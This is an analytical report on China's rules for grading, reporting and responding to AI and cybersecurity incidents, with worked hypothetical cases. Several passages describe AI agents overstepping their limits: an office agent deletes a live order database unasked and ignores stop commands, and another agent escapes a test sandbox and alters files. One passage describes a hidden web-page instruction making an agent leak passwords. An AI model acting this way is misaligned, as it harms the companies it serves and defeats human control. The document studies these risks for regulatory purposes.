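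The number of categories is also a poor guide to where the drafters expected trouble. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) names only content, data security and cyberattack incidents before adding "among others", and AI Safety in China describes the same three. The consultancy Trivium China mentions only content in the title of its note, *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), which is too narrow because the guideline also covers attacks and leaks. But the content category is broader than the table suggests. According to AI Safety in China, the guideline's examples of content incidents include an AI sharing techniques for cyberattack, hacking or data theft.

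So if a chatbot gives a user a working method for breaking into a bank, the provider should record a content incident, in the same category as a false rumour. This lets the provider act on the answer before anyone uses it against a bank. But the natural remedy for bad content is to block it, and a filter may stop that particular answer while leaving the model just as able to plan the attack.

### How the guideline sets severity

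Under the guideline, an incident's grade depends on the importance of the AI service and data affected, the seriousness of business losses, and the harm to society. Grades run from Level 1, the most serious, to Level 4. AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of Level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of Level 2.

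The factors can conflict. An outage may cost a private tutoring app a month's revenue but do no harm to society. A rumour spread by a free chatbot may lead a whole town to evacuate, with no financial loss to the provider. The examples suggest that harm to society or national security matters most at the highest severity levels. Providers have more discretion at the lowest levels, and they have an obvious interest in rating incidents as minor.

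The December 2024 draft included example cases, which Werner (2024) described in *China’s New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI*. In one, an AI system gave misleading medical information and the provider acted quickly to stop the spread and correct it. Others involved discriminatory content and false information. Werner's example of a possible Grade 1 incident was a manipulated model, or harmful content that disrupts public safety. These examples are useful for training staff, but they don't show where one grade ends and the next begins. For instance, a doctor, a lawyer and a public relations manager in the same company could reasonably disagree about how many patients would have to read the bad medical advice before the incident moved from Grade 4 to Grade 3.

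This grading is separate from the risk levels in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which are for judging AI risks rather than events.

### The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident

Before applying the numbers in the CAC's grading guide, a provider has to check that the event is a cybersecurity incident. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Measures define this as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and business applications within them, and results in negative impacts on the nation, society and economy.

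To meet the definition, an event must therefore cause harm, and that harm must matter beyond the machine. The second condition is vague. A regulator could treat it as a formality, because almost any loss to a business affects the economy a little, while a company's lawyer could argue that one customer's lost files are a private matter.

The definition is much broader on causes. It lists human factors, cyberattacks, vulnerabilities, defects or failures of software and hardware, and force majeure. The Chinese text ends the list with "and other factors" (等因素), wording the CAC repeated in answers to reporters that Huanqiu reprinted. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* also leaves the list open, with the phrase "not limited to". The definition therefore covers damage an AI system does through its own error, even if nobody attacked it and no engineer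 can find a faulty line of code.

Commentators have mostly had more familiar events in mind. The typical example in the law firm CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) is a hacker who breaks into a company's network, steals customer information and publishes it, a case in which both the harm and the culprit are clear.

Other Chinese rules define incidents more widely. Under MIIT's trial emergency plan for data security incidents, which covers industry and telecoms, an incident occurs when data is altered, destroyed, leaked, or unlawfully obtained or used, and this harms national security, the public interest or the lawful interests of a person or organisation. Harm to a single company is therefore enough, so a factory or telecoms firm that loses data may have an incident under MIIT's plan even if it can argue that it has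 none under the CAC's Measures.

### The numerical thresholds

The CAC's grading guide uses numerical thresholds to grade how serious an incident is. The figures in the table are from the draft the CAC released for comment in December 2023. The final guide keeps the draft's threshold for reporting a leak of personal information, 1 million people, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). The CAC may have changed other figures, so a company grading a real event should use the annex in force.

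| Measure of harm | Relatively major, from | Major, from | Particularly major, from |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| People whose water, power, gas, fuel, heating or transport suffers | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Outage of an entire critical information infrastructure system | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |
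| Outage of such a system's main functions | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Prohibited information stays on a home page | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Prohibited information stays on another page | 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Forwards of prohibited information on social platforms | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Views or clicks of prohibited information | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

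An incident below every threshold in the first column of numbers would normally be graded general. Meeting any one threshold is enough for a higher grade, and if an incident meets several, the company must use the highest grade. For example, a leak that affects 2 million people and causes a direct loss of 30 million yuan (about US$4.5 million) is relatively major by the number of people but major by the loss, so the company must grade it major.

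The draft also has broader tests that don't depend on these figures. For instance, an event would be particularly major if it affected the work and life of 30 per cent of a province's population, or if it involved the theft of important data, in any quantity, that posed a particularly serious threat to national security. The list ends with a catch-all for other incidents with equally serious effects.

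It is less clear how much room the final guide leaves for such judgments. The CAC says it gives quantitative indicators by "limited enumeration" (有限枚举), which could mean that the list is closed. CBL Translations translates the phrase as "listing examples", which implies that officials could add to it. The grade of an AI incident that caused serious harm of a kind not on the list would depend on which reading is right.

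Differing English names for the grades can also cause errors. CBL Translations calls the lowest reportable grade "major", Morgan Lewis calls it "relatively large", and it is "relatively major" in the table above. A multinational company that mixed these translations in its internal manual could therefore report an incident one grade too high or too low.

### A chatbot's false flood warning

Suppose that during a storm a public chatbot falsely tells a user that a dam has burst and that the authorities are hiding it. The user posts the answer, other people forward it 30,000 times, and it gets 2.5 million views before the platforms remove it. Some residents leave their homes and block the roads that rescue teams need.

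Under TC260's guideline, this is an information content incident. The business loss is probably small, but the harm to society is serious, and the provider could justify rating it either Level 1 or Level 2. Large-scale misinformation is an official example of Level 1 only if it threatens national security. A panic in one valley might not meet that condition, unless the officials in charge saw the claim of a cover-up as an attack on the state.

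The CAC's draft applies its thresholds for forwards and views only when somebody has attacked and altered an important system, such as a government portal, a major news site or an online platform, and prohibited information spreads as a result. Nobody attacked this chatbot, which produced the false warning in ordinary use, so the thresholds don't apply. If they did, the 30,000 forwards would make the incident major, the 2.5 million views would make it particularly major, and the higher grade would prevail.

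The case may not even meet the definition of an incident. The provider could argue that nothing on its network has suffered harm, since the chatbot's servers are running, its data is intact and it still answers questions. A regulator could reply that a chatbot exists to give answers, so one that invents a disaster is a business application with a defect, and that the harm to society is beyond doubt. This reading is reasonable, but it stretches the word "harm", because any seriously wrong answer would then count as damage to the application that gave it.

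If a hacker had planted the same sentence in the chatbot, the attack would meet the missing condition and the 2.5 million views would make the incident particularly major. So two events with the same text, audience and blocked roads can have different grades. The criteria fit less well when the chatbot produces the sentence without being hacked, which is the kind of event peculiar to AI.

The view thresholds suit a web page, which everyone sees in the same form, but they are harder to apply to a chatbot's private answers. Suppose 50,000 residents each ask the chatbot about the dam and receive the same false answer, and none of them shares it. This would exceed the 10,000-view threshold for a relatively major incident if each answer counts as a view, but would register no views if only public posts count.

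China has had real cases close to this one. *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Public Harm and Disrupts Disaster Response in China* (2026) is an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. According to its AI-generated summary, people in China used AI tools to make up reports of disasters and news about exams, and the rumours caused panic and disrupted emergency work. The authorities imposed administrative and criminal penalties on those responsible. Punishing users makes sense when they set out to deceive, but it would not deal with a chatbot that misled an honest user.

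Even if the provider decides that the Measures do not apply, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services still require it to stop any unlawful content it discovers, correct the model and report to the authorities, whatever the incident's grade.

### A leak of 1.2 million users' conversations

In the second case, someone breaks into a chatbot company and copies the conversations of 1.2 million users. Both documents were written for this kind of event. It easily meets the legal definition, because the thief has harmed data on the company's network and the loss of so many people's privacy is a negative effect on society.

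Under the CAC's thresholds, the leak is relatively major because it affects more than 1 million people but far fewer than 10 million. Under TC260's guideline, it is a data security incident and could rank one grade higher, at Level 2, which corresponds to major. The guideline's example of Level 2 is a mass leak of sensitive personal data, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages.

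The company has to report the leak either way, so the disagreement is less serious than it looks. The company should use the CAC's grade for its legal duty. Its own staff could still respond as the guideline recommends for Level 2, and probably should for conversations of this kind.

Counting the people affected takes care because the threshold is a number of people, while a company's records usually consist of accounts. If one account in six turns out to be a duplicate or a test account, 1.2 million accounts come to 1 million people, and any further duplicates take the leak below the threshold. Counting accounts can also understate the number of people affected, because users write about their patients, pupils and relatives, whose information has leaked too even though none of the accounts are in their names.

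Mistaking the number of conversations for the number of users would make a larger difference. If each user had four conversations, 1.2 million conversations would come from only 300,000 users. That number of users would make the incident "general", unless the financial loss or the sensitivity of the data raised its grade.

A company rarely knows these totals on the first day. It may know only that a database was open to the internet and that the logs show one large download. Since it has only hours to report, it is sensible to grade the incident by the highest credible number and correct it later. Waiting for an exact count in the hope that it falls just below a threshold, at 990,000 for example, carries considerable legal risk for a small benefit.

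### An office agent that deletes production data

In the third case, a company asks an AI agent to tidy an old folder. The agent decides that the live order database is also out of date and deletes it without being asked. The company cannot take orders for nine hours. It restores most of the data from a backup, at a direct cost of 3 million yuan.

This resembles a danger that CNCERT/CC described in its March 2026 alert on the OpenClaw agent. As Zhang and colleagues quote it, the agent could misunderstand its user's intentions and "completely delete important information such as emails and core production data". They call this a limited but real instance of an AI acting autonomously in a way its user did not want.

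The event fits the legal definition better than the chatbot's false warning does. Data was clearly harmed. The cause could be a software defect or the human decision to give the agent permission to delete databases, and the definition's open list of causes leaves room for others. The only doubt is whether harm to one company counts as a negative effect on the economy. For most companies this matters little in practice, because the incident would be classed as "general" anyway.

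The grade depends almost entirely on who the customer is and how much it loses:

| Consequence of the same deletion | Result under the CAC's draft figures |
|---|---|
| An ordinary company loses 3 million yuan and nine hours of orders | General |
| An ordinary company loses 6 million yuan | Relatively major |
| An operator of critical information infrastructure loses a main function for nine hours | Major |
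| An operator of critical information infrastructure loses an entire system for nine hours | Particularly major |

For an ordinary company, the nine hours of downtime don't count, because the table's outage thresholds apply to critical information infrastructure. Only direct financial losses count, and the company has to decide which losses are direct. The cost of restoring the database surely qualifies, but orders lost to a competitor during the outage may not.

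Grading this way makes sense because an emergency service should care more about a power grid than about a furniture shop. But the grade does not measure how badly the agent behaved. If the agent had ignored three explicit commands to stop and the backup had then worked perfectly, the incident would be graded "general", and the company would not have to report it under the Measures.

The agent's provider has a different problem, which is deciding whether a fault that affects many customers is one incident or many. Suppose the same fault hits 500 customers and costs each of them 100,000 yuan. Each customer has a general incident, but the combined loss of 50 million yuan makes a major incident. Only the provider can see that the 500 deletions have one cause, so it would have to choose to treat them as one event. That seems the better reading, because all the losses come from a single defect,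 but a provider could protect its reputation by treating them as 500 small incidents on other companies' networks.

TC260's guideline is of limited help here. A provider would classify the deletion as a data security incident, or possibly as "operating violations" if it blamed the employee who granted the permission. The incident would probably be level 4, or level 3 if the customer's data was important. TC260 wrote the guideline to implement the Interim Measures, which apply to generative AI services for the public. If the agent is sold only to businesses, its provider could argue that the guideline doesn't apply, but could still follow it voluntarily.

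### Near misses and alarming test results

The definition in the Measures requires harm, so it leaves out some of the events from which regulators could learn most. If the office agent from the earlier example sent the command to delete the order database but lacked permission, the data would survive and no customer would notice. The company could not readily call this an incident, even though the agent had made the same mistake.

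A test result is further still from meeting the definition. If a developer finds that its new model can break into a well-protected network in a simulation, no real network has been harmed. The four grades measure harm that has already happened, so they don't cover what the model might do later. Even if an agent escaped from a test environment and changed a few files on another of the developer's machines, that might not qualify as an incident. The agent would have slightly harmed a system, but it would be hard to show any effect on the state, society or the economy.

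The law firm Latham & Watkins also observed, in *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*, that the Measures appear to apply more narrowly than the reporting requirements in the Network Data Security Management Regulations. Article 10 of those Regulations, like Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law, requires companies to report security defects, vulnerabilities and other risks, whether or not they have caused damage. In both articles, it is unclear whether "other risks" include a model's tendencies or abilities.

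A regulator who wanted to apply the Measures to near misses would have some arguments. The listed causes include vulnerabilities, defects and human error, so the drafters were clearly thinking about weaknesses as well as attacks. "Harm" could include loss of control over a system, since an operator whose agent issues forbidden commands arguably no longer has a sound system, even if the commands fail. The regulator could also cite GB/T 20986-2023, the parent of both documents, which treats "security hazards" as a separate category of incident. That category covers exploitable flaws that nobody has yet exploited.

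These arguments apply reasonably well to the blocked deletion, which happened on a live system and exposed a defect that could recur. They apply poorly to the simulated break-in, because a model's skill at hacking is not a flaw in the developer's network, and the model may be working as its designers intended.

The narrow reading is probably legally correct, even for the blocked deletion. In the Chinese sentence, defects and human error are causes of harm, and harm is still required. The "security hazards" category is part of a recommended standard, which cannot override the definition in a binding measure. A company that failed to report a near miss would therefore have a strong defence against a fine under the Measures.

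The gap comes from drafting and would be easy to close. China's National Overall Emergency Response Plan already covers events that "may cause" serious harm. The OECD's monitor has separate labels for incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The CAC could borrow either approach and ask companies for a short notice when an AI system on a live service attempts a seriously harmful act and fails. It would have to set a fairly high threshold, because agents constantly make small mistakes and a regulator that received a notice of each would soon stop reading them.

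## Reporting an incident to the authorities

A company that has graded an incident as relatively major or worse has between one and four hours to report it. The deadlines come from the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, which the CAC issued on 11 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 November. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law already required companies to report incidents, but according to Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025), these laws lacked a common procedure, common grades and a single place to send the report. The Measures supply all three. They have no separate procedure for AI, so a chatbot company reports a break-in the same way an online shop does.

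### Who must report, to whom and how fast

Every network operator in China has this duty, but the deadline depends on who the operator is and what the incident affects. The CAC's answers to reporters separate the operator's deadline from the deadline of the office that receives the report:

| Case | Operator reports to | Operator's deadline | If the incident is major or particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
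| The incident involves critical information infrastructure | The protection department and the police | 1 hour | The protection department tells the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes of receiving the report |
| The operator is a central Party or state body, or directly under one | That body's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | The cyberspace office tells the national CAC within 1 hour |
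| Any other operator | The provincial CAC | 4 hours | The provincial CAC tells the national CAC within 1 hour, and informs other provincial departments |

The "protection department" is the ministry or regulator in charge of the industry concerned. If every step takes as long as the deadlines allow, news of a major incident would reach the national CAC after an hour and a half, three hours or five hours, depending on the route.

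The 30-minute deadline has caused the most confusion. In the CAC's wording, it applies to the protection department and starts when the department receives the operator's report. The operator has one hour to report, whatever the incident's grade. The news aggregator Briefly wrongly wrote that operators must report "particularly major" events within half an hour. A table in a guide for Japanese companies from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), also wrongly applies the half hour to operators of critical infrastructure.

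The one-hour deadline depends on the system affected, so it will rarely matter to a company that runs an ordinary chatbot, but it could matter to a bank whose AI agent brings down its payment system. Under the final grading guide, an outage of an entire critical system becomes relatively major after 10 minutes, and an outage of its main functions after 30 minutes, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). Latham & Watkins and DLA Piper give the same figures. The 2023 draft set these thresholds at 30 minutes and 2 hours, which JETRO still lists.

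It is less certain when the reporting period starts. Latham & Watkins found no explicit rule in the Measures and inferred from earlier CAC guidance that the period starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident. Bird & Bird also counts from discovery. In CBL Translations' version of Article 4, the operator grades an incident upon becoming aware of it and then reports, so a lawyer could argue that the four hours begin only after grading. A regulator is unlikely to accept that reading, because it would let a company gain time by grading slowly.

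Latham & Watkins also disagree with most other lawyers about the lowest grade. They read the deadlines as covering every incident that meets the legal definition, including general ones. The majority is probably right, because Article 4 attaches the procedure to the three upper grades. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* reads the article that way, as do Bird & Bird and JETRO.

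A general incident can still fall under other rules. Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies however few people are affected. A chatbot company that leaks the data of 300,000 people has no four-hour deadline, but it must still notify the authorities. It must also notify the people affected, unless its countermeasures have effectively prevented harm. Some industries, including securities and medicine, have their own rules, and MIIT's trial emergency plan covers data incidents in industry and telecoms. An operator that suspects a crime must also report it to the police.

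According to Hunton's *China Issues New Rules for Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, a Chinese company that sends data abroad must report an incident there if it affects that data. None of the 14 articles in CBL's translation contains this duty. A company that sends user data to a foreign AI provider should ask a lawyer whether the duty applies.

### What the report must contain

The Measures list eight items, and only the first two have to arrive by the deadline if the operator cannot yet establish the rest:

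1. The name of the organisation and basic information about the affected system.
2. The time, place, type and grade of the incident, the harm so far, the measures taken and how well they worked. After a ransomware attack, this includes the sum demanded, the payment method and the date.
3. How the incident may develop and what further harm it may do.
4. A preliminary analysis of the cause.
5. Leads for tracing the source, such as possible attackers, their route and the flaws they used.
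6. Planned measures and any request for help.
7. What the operator has done to preserve the scene.
8. Anything else relevant.

Item 7 concerns evidence. CBL's translation has "environmental protection at the incident site", which would puzzle an engineer.

Sources also disagree about when items 3 to 8 are due. Most law firms translate the requirement as "promptly", while CBL gives 24 hours. The official report form, which JETRO reproduces in Japanese, allows 72 hours from the first report. An operator that sends these items within a day satisfies all three versions. Operators must also report important new findings promptly. Within 30 days of finishing its response, an operator must submit a closing report on the causes, the response, the harm, who was responsible, and what it has corrected and learned.

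The form's required fields include the company, the person in charge of cybersecurity, the affected system, a short account of events, and the harm, including the number of people affected and the financial loss. It has no fields for the AI model and version that was running, the tools an agent could use, or whether a person approved the agent's action. A careful provider would include these details in the account of events, because the regulator might otherwise not learn that AI was involved.

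The form also has tick boxes for the type of incident. JETRO's version has nine, which match the categories of GB/T 20986-2023 except that "information content" is missing. A provider whose hacked chatbot spreads a false alarm would have to tick "cyberattack" or "other". The form does have boxes for general incidents and for security hazards, so a company could use it to report a near miss voluntarily.

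Operators can report incidents through six channels: the 12387 hotline, a website, a "12387" WeChat mini-program, CNCERT/CC's WeChat account, email and fax. The website and email address use CNCERT/CC's domain, so the centre presumably handles the reports. Individuals and other organisations can use the same channels. An operator of critical infrastructure should also contact its protection department and the police directly, since the 12387 channels belong to the CAC.

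Because many companies will first hear of an incident from a supplier, Article 5 requires operators to oblige suppliers of security and maintenance services, by contract or other means, to report incidents to them promptly and help with the official report. Zhong Lun's summary extends this to "other services", which could include supplying a model over the internet, while Mayer Brown mentions only security, operations and maintenance. A chatbot company that pays to use another company's model would benefit from including the clause in that contract too, since the supplier may notice a fault first.

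### The leak of 1.2 million users' conversations, hour by hour

Suppose that at 9:00 on Monday 2 March 2026 an engineer at a chatbot company finds that an intruder copied the conversations of 1.2 million users overnight. The company is an ordinary operator with no special industry rules to follow.

| Time | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The engineer alerts the security lead, who writes down the time | The four hours run from awareness |
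| By 10:00 | Staff block the intruder, save the logs and check whether the database is part of critical information infrastructure | If it were, the report would be due now |
| By 11:30 | Staff count the affected accounts and provisionally grade the leak as relatively major | It appears to affect more than 1 million people |
| By noon | The company reports the theft to the police | Suspected crime; the rule is "promptly" |
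| By 13:00 | The company sends items 1 and 2 to the provincial CAC through 12387 | Four-hour deadline |
| Monday afternoon | The company tells users what leaked, what harm may follow, what it has done, what they can do and whom to contact | Personal Information Protection Law; no fixed number of hours |
| By Thursday, 13:00 | The company sends the remaining items | 72 hours after the first report, under the form |
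| Friday 20 March | The company finishes its response | The 30 days begin |
| By Sunday 19 April | The company submits the closing report | 30-day deadline |

At this grade, the provincial CAC has no deadline for informing the national CAC. If the company found on Tuesday that the intruder had also copied an older archive, bringing the total to 11 million people, the leak would become major. The company would have to send an update promptly, and the provincial CAC would then have one hour to tell the national CAC.

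It can be hardest to decide when the reporting period starts if an alert arrives overnight. An automatic alert about a large download at 3:00 a.m. may mean a theft or a routine backup. If nobody looks at it until morning, the company can argue that it knew of no incident during the night. If an engineer looks at it at 3:30, suspects theft and takes no action, the first report is probably still due at 7:30, four hours later.

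### Duties that start before a system is damaged

The Measures require harm to a system or its data, so they don't cover much of what Chinese regulators fear from chatbots, which is the text chatbots produce. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services do cover it. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers unlawful content must promptly stop producing and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model by further training or other means, and report to the relevant authority. The article sets no deadline in hours. It also sets no severity grade or minimum number of readers, so the chatbot's false flood warning would fall under it if the warning was unlawful.

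Under the same article, a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the activity. So a provider that catches a user planning a cyberattack has to report it before any attack takes place.

If providers followed the content duty literally, they would file an enormous number of reports. A service can pass the filing tests with as many as 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000, and many of those would be unlawful content that the provider had just discovered. It seems unlikely that companies report each one or that the CAC wants them to, but the Interim Measures leave providers to judge which cases are worth reporting.

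Other duties start with a leak, a flaw or a scheduled assessment:

| What starts the duty | Rule | Deadline | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to a network, system, data or application, from relatively major upwards | Reporting Measures (2025) | 1, 2 or 4 hours | Yes |
| Unlawful content, or a user's illegal activity | Interim Measures for generative AI (2023) | Promptly | No |
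| A leak, alteration or loss of personal information, or the danger of one | Personal Information Protection Law | At once | No |
| A flaw or other risk in a network product or service that threatens national security or the public interest | Network Data Security Management Regulations | 24 hours | No |
| A scheduled assessment of important data | Network Data Security Risk Assessment Measures (2026) | Yearly, and promptly after a major change | No |

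The CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security issued the last of these on 18 June 2026, and it took effect on 20 August, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Companies that handle "important data", meaning data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or public health, must assess their data risks every year and submit a report. Other companies are encouraged to do so every three years. An AI company must do the yearly assessment only if it handles important data, and the assessment covers how it collects, stores and shares that data, not what its model can do.

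None of these duties is triggered by a test of a model's abilities. The 24-hour rule comes closest, because a company may learn of a flaw through its own testing. For example, a developer should report finding that a hidden instruction on a web page can make its agent hand over a power company's passwords, because this is a security flaw that clearly threatens the public interest. The duty to report is much less certain if the developer finds that its model can design a pathogen, because "other risks" may not include a model's abilities.

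### Penalties and leniency

The Measures contain no fines of their own and refer to the laws above them. The main penalties are these:

| Law | Ordinary breach | Refusal to correct, or harmful consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 61 | Order to correct, warning and possibly a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, plus 10,000 to 100,000 for responsible staff; in the gravest cases up to 10 million, and 1 million for staff |
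| Data Security Law, Article 45 | Order to correct, warning and possibly a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, with 10,000 to 100,000 for responsible staff | 500,000 to 2 million yuan, plus 50,000 to 200,000 for responsible staff; possible suspension or loss of licence |

Zhong Lun warn that a breach of the Measures may also violate the Personal Information Protection Law if personal information is involved. Fines under that law can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover, and responsible managers may temporarily lose the right to hold such posts.

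Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, the authorities may fine an ordinary operator for a first failure. Under the old version, according to the Beijing police's penalty guidelines, they could do so only if the operator refused to correct the problem or if harm followed, and the fine ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. JETRO overstates the change when it tells Japanese companies that every breach now brings a fine, because fines for ordinary breaches are discretionary.

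Penalties are heavier if a late, incomplete, false or concealed report leads to major harm. Officials who fail to pass reports on are also accountable.

Under Article 11, an operator may receive a lighter penalty or none if it took reasonable protective measures, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the harm and reported on time. Article 73 of the amended Cybersecurity Law adds the general grounds for leniency in the Administrative Penalty Law. According to JETRO, the authorities must not punish a minor breach that the company corrected at once and that did no harm, and they may waive the penalty for a first offender whose breach did little harm. They must also reduce the penalty for a company that volunteers facts they did not know.

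These provisions give a well-run company much more reason to report than a badly run one. DLA Piper warns that a report may prompt the authorities to examine the company's whole record on data, including whether it has carried out the compulsory scheme that sorts networks into protection levels. JETRO writes that many companies in China, including Japanese ones, have not. If such a company reported an incident, it would draw attention to this older breach and would struggle to meet the first condition for leniency. It therefore has a strong reason to classify an incident as only general, and such companies presumably have the most incidents.

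Recent police cases barely change that calculation. In October 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published three cases from Fujian province, none of which involved AI. A medical institution had copied more than 1,800 work records to an unprotected computer, a company had left its visitor register without safeguards, and another company had left a test telephone system online, where attackers took it over. The police punished all three organizations for weak protection, not for late or missing reports. They discovered the third case themselves after noticing unusual outgoing calls. However, the bureau told companies to report leaks and intrusions to the local police immediately, so the chatbot company in the example should not treat its noon call as optional.

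### Who gets to see the report

The Measures do not require the CAC to publish reports, summaries or yearly totals, and they have no confidentiality clause. Protection comes from the Cybersecurity Law, which lets departments use information from their cybersecurity work only for cybersecurity purposes and requires officials to keep personal information and trade secrets confidential. These rules probably keep a report away from competitors. They would hardly prevent the wider inquiry that DLA Piper warns about, because checking a company's data protection is arguably a cybersecurity purpose.

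Employees have some separate protection if they report a danger their company has hidden. Article 15 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025) lets anyone report activities that endanger cybersecurity and requires the authorities to keep certain information about informants confidential.

As of November 2026, no company or authority appears to have announced making or receiving a report of an AI incident under the Measures. There may have been no AI incident serious enough to require a report, companies may have failed to report some, or the reports may be secret. Outsiders cannot tell which. The first explanation is more plausible than it sounds, because the thresholds are high for an ordinary company. JETRO expects few Japanese companies in China ever to reach them.

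The secrecy makes it harder for other AI companies to learn from incidents. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the provider may explain in its closing report which permission and which misunderstanding caused the deletion. A rival with the same weakness learns of it only if CNCERT/CC turns the report into a public alert, which the Measures do not require.

### Whether four hours is too short

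Chinese officials defend the deadlines mainly by arguing that early reports limit damage. The CAC told reporters this and added that the United States, the European Union, Australia and India also have mandatory reporting. A Chinese embassy spokesperson also cited limiting harm in comments to the technology site TechRadar, according to NASNI Consultants' *China to Enforce One-Hour Deadline for Reporting Serious Cyber Incidents*. Yan Hanbing, deputy chief engineer of CNCERT/CC, cited increasingly sophisticated attacks on Chinese institutions and frequent data leaks, according to Zhong Lun.

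Other countries' rules support having a reporting duty more than they support China's short deadlines. NASNI Consultants contrast the Chinese deadlines with the 72 hours that European data protection law allows. The planned American rule for critical infrastructure also allows 72 hours, and it was still awaiting White House approval in November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Many comments on that rule asked for a narrower scope and less burden. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to the American cybersecurity agency. Other organisations can report voluntarily, and the agency can protect what they submit from disclosure.

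DLA Piper calls the Chinese timeline very tight but still advises companies to make a careful internal assessment before reporting. That is hard to do in four hours, particularly when the company must state the incident's grade and the grade depends on a count it has not finished. But the first report needs only two of the eight items, and the company can correct it later. For a stolen database, the four-hour deadline is demanding but probably workable for a company with staff on call at night.

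AI failures can also be harder to notice than break-ins, which somebody usually discovers at a particular moment. If an agent alters customer records unnoticed for six weeks, the only sign may be a series of complaints, each of which looks like the result of a clerical error. The four-hour reporting period starts when somebody connects the complaints, so the company can meet the deadline even though the harm began six weeks earlier.

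## Emergency plans and the response to an incident

A company has to limit the harm from an incident while it prepares its first report to the CAC. *数据安全事件频发，企业如何防御？（下）* (Li Jun, Huang Ying and Zhao Siyun of the law firm Han Kun, 2026) advises companies to isolate systems, repair flaws and block access at the same time as they notify regulators and the people affected. That works only if the company has decided in advance who does what. Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law therefore requires every network operator to have an emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents and to activate it when one occurs. The law doesn't require the plan to mention AI, but TC260's advisory guideline explains how to write and use a plan for a generative AI service.

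### What goes into a provider's plan

The guideline has four phases: preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and review and improvement. LexisNexis notes that, for the management side of preparation, the guideline refers to section 5.2 of GB/T 20985.1-2017, a general standard on managing information security incidents. Much of a chatbot company's plan will therefore be similar to any other company's. The plan needs senior managers' approval, a written procedure, a response team, outside contacts, training and regular tests.

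According to Digital Policy Alert, the guideline also calls for separate measures for different types and grades of incident, a knowledge base of security risks, keyword libraries, secure system settings and defences against attack. A company hardly needs a separate procedure for each of the 40 combinations of ten categories and four grades, because some incidents, such as a leak and a ransomware attack, begin with much the same steps. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice does need quite different ones.

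For a generative model, a usable plan would also have to answer some questions that a plan for an online shop can leave out:

- Who may take the model offline at three in the morning without asking the chief executive?
- Which earlier version could replace the current one, and does the company still have the filters and standing instructions that went with it?
- Which functions, such as web search or file access, can staff switch off separately?
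- Which other companies run products on the model, and who can reach them at night?

A company can return to an earlier model only if it has kept a copy. GB/T 45654 calls for backups of data, models, frameworks and tools, together with a recovery strategy.

### From the first alert to the decision to act

In the monitoring phase, the provider analyses its data and sets up automatic alerts. For a chatbot, a sudden rise in blocked answers or a cluster of complaints about one subject might trigger an alert. The response team then assesses the event, grades it and starts the matching part of the plan.

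Digital Policy Alert's summary separates immediate reporting, for incidents at Level 3 (relatively major) and above, from routine reporting for lower-level incidents. A legal commentary on Mondaq, *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, gives more precise triggers for immediate reporting. The provider should report an incident at once if it is at least relatively major, such as a serious breach of core socialist values or a large data leak, and has happened five times within 24 hours, has affected more than 10,000 users, or may have a bad influence on society.

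The 10,000-user trigger also covers a false answer repeated in thousands of private chats, which the CAC's thresholds for views and forwards may not cover. The third trigger is so broad that a cautious provider would report almost any politically sensitive error of that grade.

### Containment, repair and recovery

The guideline's response phase includes investigation, handling the incident, recovery and testing the service. In Werner's account of the 2024 draft, the responses ranged from adjusting the system to suspending the service. For a generative model, the main choices are these:

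| Measure | When it fits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the output | The model repeats one identifiable statement | The model may rephrase it, and the filter may also block true statements on the subject |
| Suspend one function | The fault comes from a particular tool or source, such as web search | Users lose the function, and the fault may have a second cause |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The fault appeared after an update | Faults that the update had repaired come back |
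| Take the service offline | Staff cannot tell how far the fault extends, or the harm is grave | Every use stops, including those that customers depend on |

Staff should save the evidence before they change anything. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. To reproduce a bad answer, investigators need the full conversation, the exact model version and its settings, the standing instructions, any web pages or files the model had read, and the filters' decisions. For an agent, they also need its tool calls and a record of who approved them. Deleting unlawful content from the service doesn't have to destroy this evidence, because the company can keep a copy that only investigators can open. The company also needs to keep a copy of the faulty model, because retraining would otherwise overwrite the version under investigation.

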